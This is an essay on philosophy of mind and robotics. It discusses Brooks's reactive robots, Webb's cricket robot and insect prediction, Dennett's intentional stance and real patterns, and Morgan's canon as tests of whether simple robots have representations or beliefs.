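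By 1991 Brooks was rejecting as "invalid" the criticism that he had banned representation altogether. He had rejected the traditional schemes of artificial intelligence and explicit representations of goals, but his robots could contain "partial models of the world". This fits the 1986 paper, which lists map building as a crucially important future layer. The ban on explicit goals is harder to reconcile with Pathplan, which receives its target as an angle and a distance. Kirsh (1991) suggests a way to reconcile them in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals covaried with things outside, so Kirsh reasons that by "representation" Brooks must have meant something stronger, probably symbols that a system can combine into larger expressions. On that reading, Pathplan's angle and distance do not count as representations.

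Another of the laboratory's robots, Toto, had a lasting map. Maja Mataric programmed it to wander around offices and assign a small network of finite state machines to each landmark it detected, with links between neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer excited that landmark's network. The excitation spread along the links, adding up the length of each route, and when it reached the network for Toto's current position, it indicated the direction of the shortest route. Brooks stressed that this map was not central or symbolic and that no separate program manipulated it. But it still met the definition of a map, because its links matched the layout of the building and Toto used that match to find its way.

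Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that Brooks really rejected central control rather than representation. Müller argues that Brooks's robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional programs do, since the symbols in a traditional program mean something to its programmers but nothing to the machine. The claim that they mean nothing to the machine goes too far if a representation only has to guide behaviour in the right way, because Toto's map does that whether or not anybody interprets it. The point about control is more persuasive, and it explains how Brooks could allow Toto a map without changing his mind.

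### How the robot cricket finds a song

A female cricket finds a mate by moving towards a male's song. She has to respond to the right species, locate the sound and settle on one male when several are singing. *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, by Webb and Harrison, describes a robot that has no separate process for recognising the song. An engineer might have started with such a process and added another for each of the other jobs.

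A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and a tube inside the body connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum from both sides. The robot has two microphones 18 millimetres apart, and a circuit delays the signal from each by 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the signal at the other. Sound takes about the same time to travel between the microphones. When a song comes from directly to the left, the right microphone therefore picks it up just as the delayed copy from the left arrives, and the two cancel. At the left microphone, the copy from the right is 106 microseconds late, because the sound's travel time adds to the circuit's delay. That is half a cycle of a 4.7-kilohertz tone, so subtracting the copy doubles the signal. At 9.4 kilohertz it would be a full cycle, and the left signal would cancel as well. Echoes and imperfect circuits blur these results, but the robot has no other filter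 for pitch.

Four simulated neurons control the robot's turns. Each ear drives an auditory neuron, which fires sooner when the signal is stronger. The auditory neuron excites an output neuron on its own side and weakens the corresponding connection on the other side, so whichever auditory neuron fires first determines the direction. Each time an output neuron fires, the robot turns to that neuron's side.

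The same circuit makes the robot respond selectively to rhythm. A connection between two neurons weakens when signals arrive in quick succession and recovers only during a gap. The output neuron usually needs several bursts of sound before it fires, and its charge leaks away between them. It is therefore less likely to fire if the syllables come too fast for the connection to recover, or so slowly that the charge from one is gone before the next arrives.

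Webb tested the robot with syllables at nine intervals, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot tracked the sound at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, most closely between 34 and 50, and did not track it at the others. Real crickets prefer a very similar range.

Biologists had taken some of the cricket's other behaviour as evidence of a separate song recogniser. When a song comes from directly overhead, giving no clue to direction, crickets still walk and turn as though tracking something. If a continuous tone also plays on one side, they turn away from it, towards the side where the song's rhythm is clearer. The robot did both. It meandered under an overhead song because its two sides were never perfectly matched, and it turned away from the continuous tone because the tone weakened the connection on one side and left the other in control. Although nobody had designed its circuit to make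 choices, the robot went to one of two speakers playing the same song, and to the louder one if they differed. When one speaker played syllables at 40 milliseconds and the other at 60, it chose the faster song, as crickets do.

### The idle neuron

In 1984 the biologist Klaus Schildberger reported neurons in the cricket's brain that fired most for the songs crickets were most likely to approach, so these neurons seemed to be responsible for recognising the song. In Webb's robot, one of the output neurons was misleading because its firing rate matched the robot's preferences without causing them.

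The neuron's individual firings triggered turns, but nothing in the robot measured how often they came. The robot's preference depended on how quickly the connections weakened with use and the charge leaked away, and it responded much sooner than it could have if it had waited for a reliable estimate of the firing rate. A researcher who recorded from this neuron without knowing the circuit would have had good evidence for the false conclusion that the robot contained a song recogniser.

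This doesn't show that Schildberger's neurons are idle too. Webb and Harrison claim only that the evidence so far "does not require a more complex explanation" than their circuit, and say that finding out how crickets actually do it will take more biology. A cricket has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons as the robot. Premise 2 would turn their caution into a denial because, under it, nobody should attribute a mechanism that the evidence does not require. That is reasonable for the robot, whose wiring is known, but for the cricket it would be a guess about several hundred thousand neurons that nobody has fully traced.

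### A reflex that opposed the robot's own turns

The robot had only one task, so Webb and Harrison added a second. Many animals, including people, have a reflex that turns their body or eyes back to stabilise them when the whole visual scene appears to rotate, usually because they have drifted off course. Harrison had built a chip that detects this kind of motion in much the way an insect's brain does. Webb and Harrison mounted it on a larger robot with the same hearing circuit and added the chip's signal to the motor commands.

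The two behaviours clashed at once. When the robot turned left towards a song, the scene swept to the right, and the reflex turned the robot back. Biologists had known of this problem for decades. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that an animal predicts the visual motion its own turn will cause and cancels it. Others suggested that the nervous system switches off the reflex during deliberate turns.

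Webb and Harrison chose to switch the reflex off. Predicting the chip's signal exactly seemed impractical, because it depends on the pattern of the scene as well as the speed of the turn, and the cancelling signal would have to arrive at the right moment. There was also evidence that locusts switch the reflex off when escaping and houseflies when chasing. On a level floor, the robot was already good at reaching the speaker, and adding the reflex did not significantly shorten its path.

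They then made the left wheel run 20 per cent faster than the right. Without correction, a robot with this fault drives in a circle whose radius is 5.5 times the distance between its wheels. The fault was realistic, because crickets often veer to one side too.

| Left wheel | Stabilising reflex | Result |
|---|---|---|
| normal | absent | reached the speaker in 20 of 22 trials |
| normal | present | reached it in every trial |
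| 20 per cent faster | absent | reached it in half of 10 trials |
| 20 per cent faster | present | reached it in all but one trial |

The reflex made up for most of the fault. The robot did not combine sound and vision into a single picture of its surroundings, and the only link between the two systems was a signal that turned one of them off. Webb and Harrison concluded that a predictive signal "is not needed". Premise 1 still held for this robot after a second sense was added.

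### Prediction in insects

If the robot switches a reflex off while turning at 20 degrees a second and a slipping wheel adds another 5, nothing corrects the extra 5 until the turn is over. A robot that predicted the visual effect of the intended turn could subtract it, and the reflex would respond to the remaining 5. The prediction would come from a forward model, which Clark and Grush had proposed as the simplest full representation.

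*The minds of insects* (Webb, 2019) reviews evidence that insects do something of this kind. The clearest evidence comes from fruit flies. In 2015 Anmo Kim and colleagues held flies in place and recorded from the neurons that drive their stabilising reflex as the flies spontaneously tried to turn. These neurons received a signal from inside the brain that was opposite in sign to the expected visual input and about the right size to cancel it. The signal also matched the direction and timing of each turn, which it would not need to do if it only switched the reflex off.

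A singing male cricket can still hear his rivals because a neuron, which researchers have identified, carries a signal timed to each of his own chirps that reduces his response to it. Dragonflies chasing prey move their heads to keep it in the sharpest part of their view. If the prey flies at a constant speed, the head moves with effectively no delay, which would be impossible if the dragonfly had to see an error before correcting it. When the prey swerves unexpectedly, the head lags behind.

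A ring of neurons in the fruit fly's brain also tracks which way the fly is facing. A patch of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, and in the dark it persists and still follows the turns. It isn't clear whether this depends on prediction or on signals from the fly's legs and body. Either way, the patch stands in for the fly's heading relative to surroundings the fly can no longer see.

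Webb's view had shifted by 2019. She called predictive cancellation the solution that "seems obvious" and asked whether the cricket might have internal representations after all. She left that question open and did not return to detailed world models. She argued that an animal needs to turn sensory signals into movement, and that reconstructing an accurate picture of their causes rarely helps. She suggested that prediction might be needed even for basic control of movement, and that more elaborate representation could build on it. She also found no neural evidence that insects represent probabilities, although some theories of the human brain would lead one to expect that they do.

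The robot and the fly resolve the same conflict differently, although they might look much alike from outside. Researchers learned about the fly's prediction by recording from its neurons. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a robot but false of the animal it imitates, so the robot's success is only weak evidence about the animal. How much the fly's signal represents is also debatable. The signal cancels a rotation that is happening at the time, so it is a much weaker example of a representation than a map of somewhere out of sight.

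### Whether reactive designs scale up

A critic can accept all of this and reply that finding a loudspeaker is a modest achievement. Kirsh made this point in an article he wrote in 1987. He accepted that much skilled activity needs no concepts. People may even do a jigsaw largely by looking, if the shapes and the picture leave little doubt about where each piece goes. But someone with the concept of red can notice what an apple and a tin of paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might have been red. Kirsh could not see how better links between sensing and action would supply these abilities. He also rejected the complaint that reasoning with representations is too slow for real life, pointing out that a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

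Luc Steels came to a similar conclusion after building reactive robots. Around 1990 he and the ethologist David McFarland made new versions of Grey Walter's tortoises from Lego. Steels's *Intelligence with Representation* describes how the robots steered by light to a charging station. Boxes with lamps inside drew on the same power supply, and a robot could dim a lamp by pushing against its box, which left more power for charging. The robots moved toward the lamps' infrared light and backed off when they bumped into something. As a result, they kept ramming the boxes until the lamps dimmed, even though they had no module for pushing boxes.

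These robots stored a little information about the past. If a robot could not fill its battery, it raised a number that controlled how strongly the boxes attracted it. With two robots in the arena, this sometimes led one to do twice as much work as the other. But the number did not record when a shortage had happened or what had caused it, and a robot could not have used it to tell another robot about an empty charging station. Steels concluded that playing down representation had worked well for behaviour in the robot's immediate surroundings but had failed for language and for memory of particular events. Both often concern absent things, and Clark and Toribio had said that representations would be hardest to avoid in such cases.

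Müller cites three practical problems with reactive robots from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence. The robots fail when they have to combine sensor data over time in complicated ways, their tasks are hard to change, and their behaviour becomes hard to understand when many modules interact. Müller adds other abilities that look difficult without central representations, including memory, language, thinking about what might have been, and combining several senses. Combining senses is less of an obstacle than it seems, since Webb and Harrison combined hearing and vision with one inhibitory link.

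Brooks replied in 1991 that nobody could yet show that his approach would scale up, but that nobody could show this for traditional artificial intelligence either. He pointed to the progress from Allen, which had two motors and a dozen sonars, to his laboratory's newest six-legged robot, which had 23 motors and over 150 sensors. Toto had shown that the approach allowed plans, goals and predictions. He also rejected the compromise of putting a reasoning program on top of a reactive one, because he thought it would only postpone the failure of the reasoning part.

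The appeal to Toto helps Brooks as an engineer but does not support premise 1. Toto could plan a route to a distant landmark because it had a map, a representation spread over many small parts. It therefore shows that a robot without central control can handle some absent things, but not that it can do so without representation. Müller remarks that Brooks published a few very influential articles around 1990 and then said almost nothing more on the subject. Philosophers kept trying to answer the challenge for him, but Facchin, who is on their side, concedes that their attempts have not convinced believers in representation.

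The dispute involved more than a choice between reactive robots and Shakey. Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton point out in *Yesterday the Earwig, Today Man, Tomorrow the Earwig?* that critics such as Kirsh and Clark wanted revised kinds of representation, closely tied to action, rather than a return to the old all-purpose world model.

Most engineers adopted the compromise that Brooks had rejected. Müller reported in 2007 that commercial robots usually had several layers, of which only the lowest was reactive. In 2019 Webb found that robot engineers still generally treated an accurate world model as the first step, though the models had become probabilistic. In some newer robots, the layers are trained neural networks. Helix, which the company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, uses a large network to interpret camera images and spoken instructions seven to nine times a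 second. This network passes a list of numbers to a smaller, faster one, which sends movement commands 200 times a second.

Brooks could say what every wire in Allen carried because he had decided it. In Helix, training determined the numbers that pass between the two networks, so its builders cannot establish or refute premise 1 just by consulting their design.

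## The intentional stance: attributing beliefs and aims from behaviour

Helix's builders cannot look up what its internal numbers stand for, but they can still try to predict what the robot will do. Daniel Dennett's account of belief starts from prediction rather than the machinery. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an inner fact that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is like having talent or style, where the answer depends partly on what the judge cares about. Dennett draws on both views, arguing that belief is objective but can be detected only by adopting a certain method of prediction and seeing how well it works.

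### Three ways of predicting

To take the physical stance is to predict what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when foreseeing what will happen to a pot left on the burner. This should work for anything in principle, but for most complicated things the calculation is hopeless. To take the design stance is to ignore the physics and assume that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or, in Dennett's example, full of liquid helium, the prediction fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

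The intentional stance ignores the design as well. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to pursue those wants in the light of those beliefs. Someone taking this stance towards Brooks's robot Allen might say that it wants to reach the far side of the room and knows that a person is in the way, so it will go round. This is much quicker than adding up the pushes from every obstacle, but it gives only the rough route.

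Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A person in a room will know where the door is, but not the ratio of spectacles to trousers. False beliefs need a further explanation, which usually rests on true ones. A man may believe there is a snake on the barstool because he believes, correctly, that he seems to see one. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones, such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them. The predictor also assumes at first that the system is perfectly rational, and revises that assumption when the system falls short.

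The intentional stance often fails to pick out a single action. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so an opponent who assumes that the player wants to win can rule out the rest. Dennett finds that the stance also works, at least a little, on clams, thermostats and even apple trees, some of which are "cautious about concluding that it is spring".

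### Why the lectern does not qualify

Dennett holds that anything "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to count far too many things as believers. As he points out, one could treat the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Treating it this way would correctly predict that it stays put.

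The prediction that the lectern will stay still is correct but useless, because everybody already knew it would and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. An agent that wanted to stay at the centre would try to get back if someone pushed it into the corridor. The lectern just stands there, so anyone who still wants to explain it by that desire has to give it a new belief about where the centre is, and another after the next push. But if someone shuts one door between a hungry dog and its dinner, the dog will try another, and we can predict both attempts from the same desire.

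In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) sides with Dennett. His unity condition allows us to attribute beliefs only when doing so unites behaviours that no single mechanical description unites. This condition, too, would rule out attributing beliefs to the lectern.

The thermostat is a harder case because people differ in whether they find it useful to attribute beliefs to it. Someone with little mechanical knowledge may find it helpful to think the thermostat believes the room is cold, while an engineer, as McCarthy noted, can explain it without attributing beliefs. Dennett denies that this difference between observers settles whether the thermostat has beliefs. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. He therefore counts the thermostat as a believer, though as the most degenerate case that could hold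 anyone's attention for more than a moment.

### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett suggests that an ordinary thermostat might have about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold, that the boiler is off, and that turning on the boiler will warm the room. He then withdraws most of this claim, because the device has no concept of heat or of boilers. Strictly, it can believe only that something, A, is too F or too G, and that to make A more F it should do K. The same control unit could regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were attached to a speedometer and a throttle. Its state is about this boiler only because somebody wired it to it, much as the vending machine's state came to be about balboas when its owner shipped it to Panama.

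Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, so that it has a second way to detect that the room is cold, and an ear so that people can tell it. With some geography, it can conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each belief-like state can now arise in several ways and have several uses. The state for "too cold" might arise from a temperature reading, a complaint or a date, and might lead the device to light the boiler, order fuel or look for a draught.

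This device could not control a water tank, because it responds to shivering and complaints, which water does not produce. The more connections it has, the fewer things its states could be about if it is to keep working. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though others always remain possible in principle. This partly answers Dewhurst's point about the circuit that computes AND on one reading and OR on another, because a machine that sees, listens and buys fuel has fewer practical readings than a single circuit.

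The surroundings also constrain the device's state. A simple thermostat moved to a train would carry on as before, whereas the enriched one would register the change and enter a different state. People have so many connections to their surroundings that Dennett has to borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth to describe a change of surroundings they would not notice. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet that differs from this one only in ways they cannot detect.

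A fair objection is that something can fit only one thing without being about it. A key with complicated teeth fits only one lock, but nobody thinks the key is about the lock. Dennett can answer that a key does not change shape when someone changes the lock, and that crediting a key with beliefs does not help anyone predict what it will do. This answer handles the key example, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks original intentionality is more than a very rich set of connections, because Dennett offers nothing more. He writes that there is "no magic moment" in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents its world.

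### Finding the representations afterwards

According to Dennett, people first discover that the intentional stance works on some object, and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A state can be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system. Someone who uses the argument against robot minds reverses this order, looking for inner representations first and, having found none, concluding that the robot understands nothing. On Dennett's view, an engineer could not show that a robot has no beliefs just by searching it for maps and symbols, because the search would not settle what counts as a representation.

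In Dennett's sense, even the simple thermostat has a "minimally demanding representation of the world", so premise 1 would be false of nearly every machine worth treating as an agent. This is a weaker objection to the premise than it seems, because Dennett counts what is merely implicit in a system's organisation, which the premise can grant as tacit information. He also leaves open whether a given believer has any stand-ins or models.

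Dennett thinks his behavioural test for belief restricts what can be inside a believer, because nothing with a simple interior could behave as flexibly as a believer does. Control theorists have tried to prove mathematical versions of this idea. A standard challenge to it is Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table.

Dennett treats why the stance works on people as a separate question. His easy answer is that evolution has designed people to believe and want roughly what they should. A harder answer would explain how the brain does this, which nobody knew in 1981. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a popular hypothesis that the brain contains a language of thought. Each belief would have an inner state whose parts correspond roughly to the words of a sentence, and physical processes would mirror the person's inferences.

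Dennett expected some weaker version of the idea that brains represent things in a language-like code to prove correct. He argued that making a machine's task ten per cent larger tends to make its insides many times more complex, yet brains of limited size keep learning new words and skills. They must therefore use a compact and endlessly extendable form of representation, and human language is the only known model of one. He admits that this argument amounts to asking what else it could be. It is weaker now that neural networks handle open-ended language without anyone having written such a code into them, although training may have produced something similar.

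He insists that two claims are separate. The first is that belief and desire capture a pattern in people's behaviour. The second is that another pattern of roughly the same shape exists in the brain and produces the behavioural one. He argues that doubting the second claim gives no reason to doubt the first.

### The program that "thinks" it should get its queen out

Dennett's best-known example of a belief with no inner counterpart comes from the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for prediction, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained many explicit representations, none of which meant "I should get my queen out early".

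In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. It also scores moves largely on aggressiveness, because its designer was thinking of the middle and end of the game. Pawns and knights have few aggressive moves early on, so nothing scores well enough, and the program turns to the queen far too soon. In the second, the cause lies partly outside the program. Its tactics for controlling the centre are so poor that good opponents can force it to bring out the queen to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal.

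Cummins denies that the program believes it should do this, even if its instructions include a rule to do so. A system can use a belief as a premise in reasoning and can revise it in the light of evidence. The program can use its record of where the pieces stand as a premise, and could revise that record in the light of evidence if it were able to learn. It can do neither with a rule that it merely carries out, just as a rubber band carries out the rule "if pulled, then stretch" without believing it.

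Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, suggests that the program has a tacit desire instead. A system tacitly desires whatever its behaviour has the function of bringing about, provided no inner state has the function of triggering the behaviour for that purpose. A fungus that throttles roundworms, for example, would tacitly want to kill them. The proposal rightly excludes planets, which follow Kepler's laws but have no function. But it fits the chess program badly. In both of Cummins's versions, bringing the queen out early is a side effect that the designer never intended, so by Chandler's own standard the program would have no desire to do it.

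Dennett's test also may not support the remark that the chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The test credits a system with the beliefs that appear in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. If the queen comes out because opponents draw it out, it will stay on its starting square against an opponent too weak to do so, and anyone relying on the supposed belief will predict wrongly. The example still shows that a mental description can be useful when nothing inside the system matches it. Even on Dennett's view, whether the description is also true depends on how wide a range of situations it predicts correctly.

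### Martians who do not need the stance

To many critics this sounds like convenient make-believe, and some of Dennett's own phrases encouraged them. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's earlier description of beliefs as "idealized fictions". Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, attribute to Dennett a sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, only an indispensable way of talking.

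The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the difficulty by imagining Martians who are so good at physics that they understand people as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles involved, without needing to think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. If belief is only a matter of useful prediction, people would seem to be believers only for observers with limited brains.

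Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move and vocal cords will vibrate. Countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see what all those movements have in common, they have missed a fact about the world, even though all their predictions come true.

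He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. The human hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, confirming that the caller is coming home early with the boss and asking the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision at a junction five miles off. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

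The Martians raise the same difficulty for premise 2 as the physiologist who explains a burnt hand's movements without mentioning pain. A defender of the premise could say that the Martians' account is not a full explanation because it leaves out what the different ways of ordering shares have in common. But then an account of a robot's wiring might not be a full explanation either, which would make premise 1 harder to establish.

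### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anybody has found that description. His example uses frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black squares. A computer then flips some of the dots at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a shorter message can describe the squares and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the list takes 90 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, such a list would be longer than the original, but a more efficient code could still get the exceptions into about 730 bits. With half of them wrong, the frame can no longer be compressed.

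John Conway's Game of Life is a more lifelike example. Each cell of a grid is either on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. With enough gliders and other parts, one could in principle build a general-purpose computer and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out the best move on the board. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but a person can do it in their head.

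Nothing in this world is hidden, and the single rule predicts every cell perfectly, yet an observer can still find the chess player in the grid. Knowing a robot's mechanism completely therefore does not rule out its having beliefs. However, a mental description saves an immense amount of work for the chess-playing grid but hardly any for Vehicle 2a, whose wiring takes one sentence to describe.

Dennett calls this position mild realism. He accepts its odd consequence that if two observers attribute different beliefs to someone and predict her equally well in the long run, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she really believes. Suppose Brown and Jones credit a woman called Ella with somewhat different beliefs and desires. Both predict her behaviour far better than chance, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat the wrong prediction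 as one of the errors that any such scheme makes, as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner.

Most people will find that hard to accept about Ella. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program can do the interpreting. The result therefore depends more on the system and less on the observer's ingenuity.

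### Whether beliefs have to be inner causes

Fodor thought that mild realism left out the most important thing about beliefs, their role in causing behaviour. If someone goes to the fridge because she believes there is milk in it, the belief is apparently one of the causes of her going. Fodor held that beliefs and desires are inner states with definite contents, and that these states cause behaviour. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Chandler explains how Fodor dealt with cases like the chess program through a comparison with water. People once called all sorts of liquids water, until chemists found that H2O was what quenched thirst and that the other liquids counted as water only because they contained it. Similarly, on Fodor's view, belief talk explains behaviour only in the core cases, where an inner state with the right content causes it.

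That would make premise 3 true of belief, at least in the core cases, and would probably disqualify every robot built on Brooks's principles. But it is a demanding standard. The philosopher Fred Dretske also held that beliefs are inner states whose contents help to explain behaviour, yet he still needed tacit beliefs. In his example, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. Inner states correspond to its hunger and to its seeing the light, but none corresponds to its belief that pressing the lever brings food. That belief is embodied in the way the other two states have come to produce the movement. Dretske still counted it as a belief because it links states that already have content.

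Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, answers that the usefulness of belief talk does not prove Fodor's realism. Everyone in the dispute agrees that people cannot do without such talk. Dennett complains that Fodor's argument from this fact ends in the merely tactical point that we had better hold on to beliefs because nobody knows how to give them up. He is still happy to try out realism as a hypothesis. He compares it to treating genes as simple, separate items, which taught biologists a great deal even if the details of DNA later showed that this was too simple.

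Dennett still has to explain how beliefs can cause behaviour. He had compared them to centres of gravity, which are real enough to calculate with but can't be found by cutting an object open. It is hard to see how something like that could make anyone go to the fridge. Dennett replies with the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Experimenters identify causes by varying one thing and seeing what else changes, so by that standard what people believe is a cause. Fodor could agree and add that the sign works only because it alters something inside each reader. They disagree about whether that something has to be a separate state for each belief.

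In an example from Dennett, a computer scatters black dots around five centres so that they blur into white. It then repeatedly picks a narrow window at random and turns every dot in it to the majority colour. Fairly sharp-edged bars appear, although no step specified an edge. Tidy beliefs might likewise emerge from untidy processes in the brain, especially when people have to put them into words. The example shows only that this is possible, but that is enough to counter the claim that beliefs must be separate inner items.

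Inner causes would, however, help to explain why a prediction should hold in new circumstances. A commenter on the online post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* asks why treating an AI system as an agent should work in a very different situation, even if it has worked in every situation so far. Someone who knows Vehicle 2a's wiring can predict that it will stop appearing to fear light when the lamp is straight ahead, but an observer with only a record of past successes cannot.

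### Irrational people and remote-controlled puppets

Stich objects that the stance assumes too much rationality. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change for a quarter, customers suppose that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat them. That explanation makes no sense if believers are by definition ideally rational. Appealing to evolution doesn't justify this assumption, because false beliefs can be useful. An animal that falls ill once and then treats all similar foods as poisonous will be wrong about most of them but may live longer.

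Dennett sometimes replied that such lapses take the predictor back to the design stance. In a passage Stich quotes, he grants instead that people correct their attributions with what they have learned about human failings, though he adds that this knowledge rests on a framework of ideal rationality. Stich thinks the framework is unnecessary. In his view, people measure others against themselves, and can easily attribute familiar mistakes but not bizarre ones. He also doubts that anyone knows what a creature ought to believe, such as whether a frog should believe that there is an insect on its right or just that there is food there. Dennett can explain the lemonade stand with only the reply about correcting attributions, because he already tells the predictor to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards.

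Stich's other objection concerns inner processes. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different kind of computation. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. Yet Dennett also conceded that people would no longer count as believers if they turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich replies that these people would be just as predictable after the discovery as before, so if the discovery matters, there must be more to belief than predictability.

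Dennett could say that the believer is the puppet together with its controller, since the pattern disappears when the signal stops. The same reply applies to a robot that a hidden human controls remotely. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes that observers need to know where the behaviour comes from before they can say whose beliefs they have found. This requirement is much weaker than Fodor's, because it excludes the puppet without requiring Sally, or a reactive robot, to contain a separate state for each belief.

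### Belief and desire without feeling

The intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to a system, but does not by itself settle whether the system feels anything. If a robot pulls its arm back from a hot plate, an observer who assumes that it wants to avoid damage and believes the plate is hot will expect it to reach round the plate next time. The prediction is the same whether or not the heat hurts the robot. Dennett includes the absence of pain among the basic desires to attribute to people, but to predict their behaviour, an observer need only treat pain as something they avoid.

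In an early passage that Stich quotes, Dennett wrote that some computers are undeniably intentional systems "whether or not any computer can be conscious, or have thoughts or desires". *True Believers* drops the reservation about thoughts and desires, but contains no matching argument about consciousness. Dennett also hoped to account for pain, dreams and mental images in terms of intentional systems. To do so, he would have to show that being in pain consists only of the sorts of state that the stance attributes. Predicting a robot's movements, however successfully, could not show that.

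## How much mental vocabulary a simple robot warrants

Dennett holds that a thermostat just barely counts as a believer. Premise 2 of the argument against robot minds implies that it isn't one, because an engineer can explain a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Lloyd Morgan, John McCarthy and Jonathan Bennett each proposed a more precise rule for when a mental word is justified, and their rules give different answers about the same machines.

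### Morgan's canon

In the late 19th century, naturalists relied heavily on anecdotes about clever animals. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, first published in 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set the rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog Tony could open a latched gate with his head, and a stranger might have thought he understood the latch. But Morgan had watched the trick develop and knew that Tony had learned it by trial and error, as Fitzpatrick and Goodrich recount in *Building a science of animal minds*.

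Morgan justified the canon by arguing that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so a given animal's species may not yet have developed the higher ones. He also thought that people easily misjudge other minds because they can directly examine only their own. He compared the psychologist to an intelligent chronometer that knows only its own works. Such a chronometer would probably assume that a mainspring drove every other timepiece, including a kitchen clock that runs on falling weights.

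Morgan did not defend the canon as a preference for simple explanations, though later writers often do. He admitted that it is often simpler to suppose that an animal reasons than to reconstruct how it learned, but argued that the simpler explanation need not be true. For example, a sudden crack in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than long ages of erosion.

Simplicity can also be measured in several ways. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* gives the example of similar behaviour in humans and a closely related primate. Crediting both with the same higher mental process requires only one evolutionary change, in a common ancestor, whereas giving each its own mechanism requires two. An explanation by trial and error may also require more assumptions about the animal's past experience. The same difficulty arises with Brooks's robot Herbert. "It sees the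 can and reaches for it" is a simpler account of its behaviour than the true one, which is that the arm starts searching whenever the wheels stop.

Fitzpatrick and Goodrich show that when a lower explanation was available, Morgan sometimes accepted it and sometimes only declined to assume the higher one. Premise 2 requires the stronger conclusion that the higher faculty is absent. Fitzpatrick objects that the usual worry about attributing too much to animals cannot justify this conclusion, since attributing too little is also a mistake and an observer without decisive evidence can stay neutral.

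Another reason the canon supports premise 2 less than it seems to is that it compares one mental process with another, such as reasoning with trial-and-error learning, while premise 2 compares mental explanations with purely mechanical ones. Morgan held that mental processes accompany processes in the nervous system, so an account of Tony's nerves would not have competed with an account of what Tony had learned.

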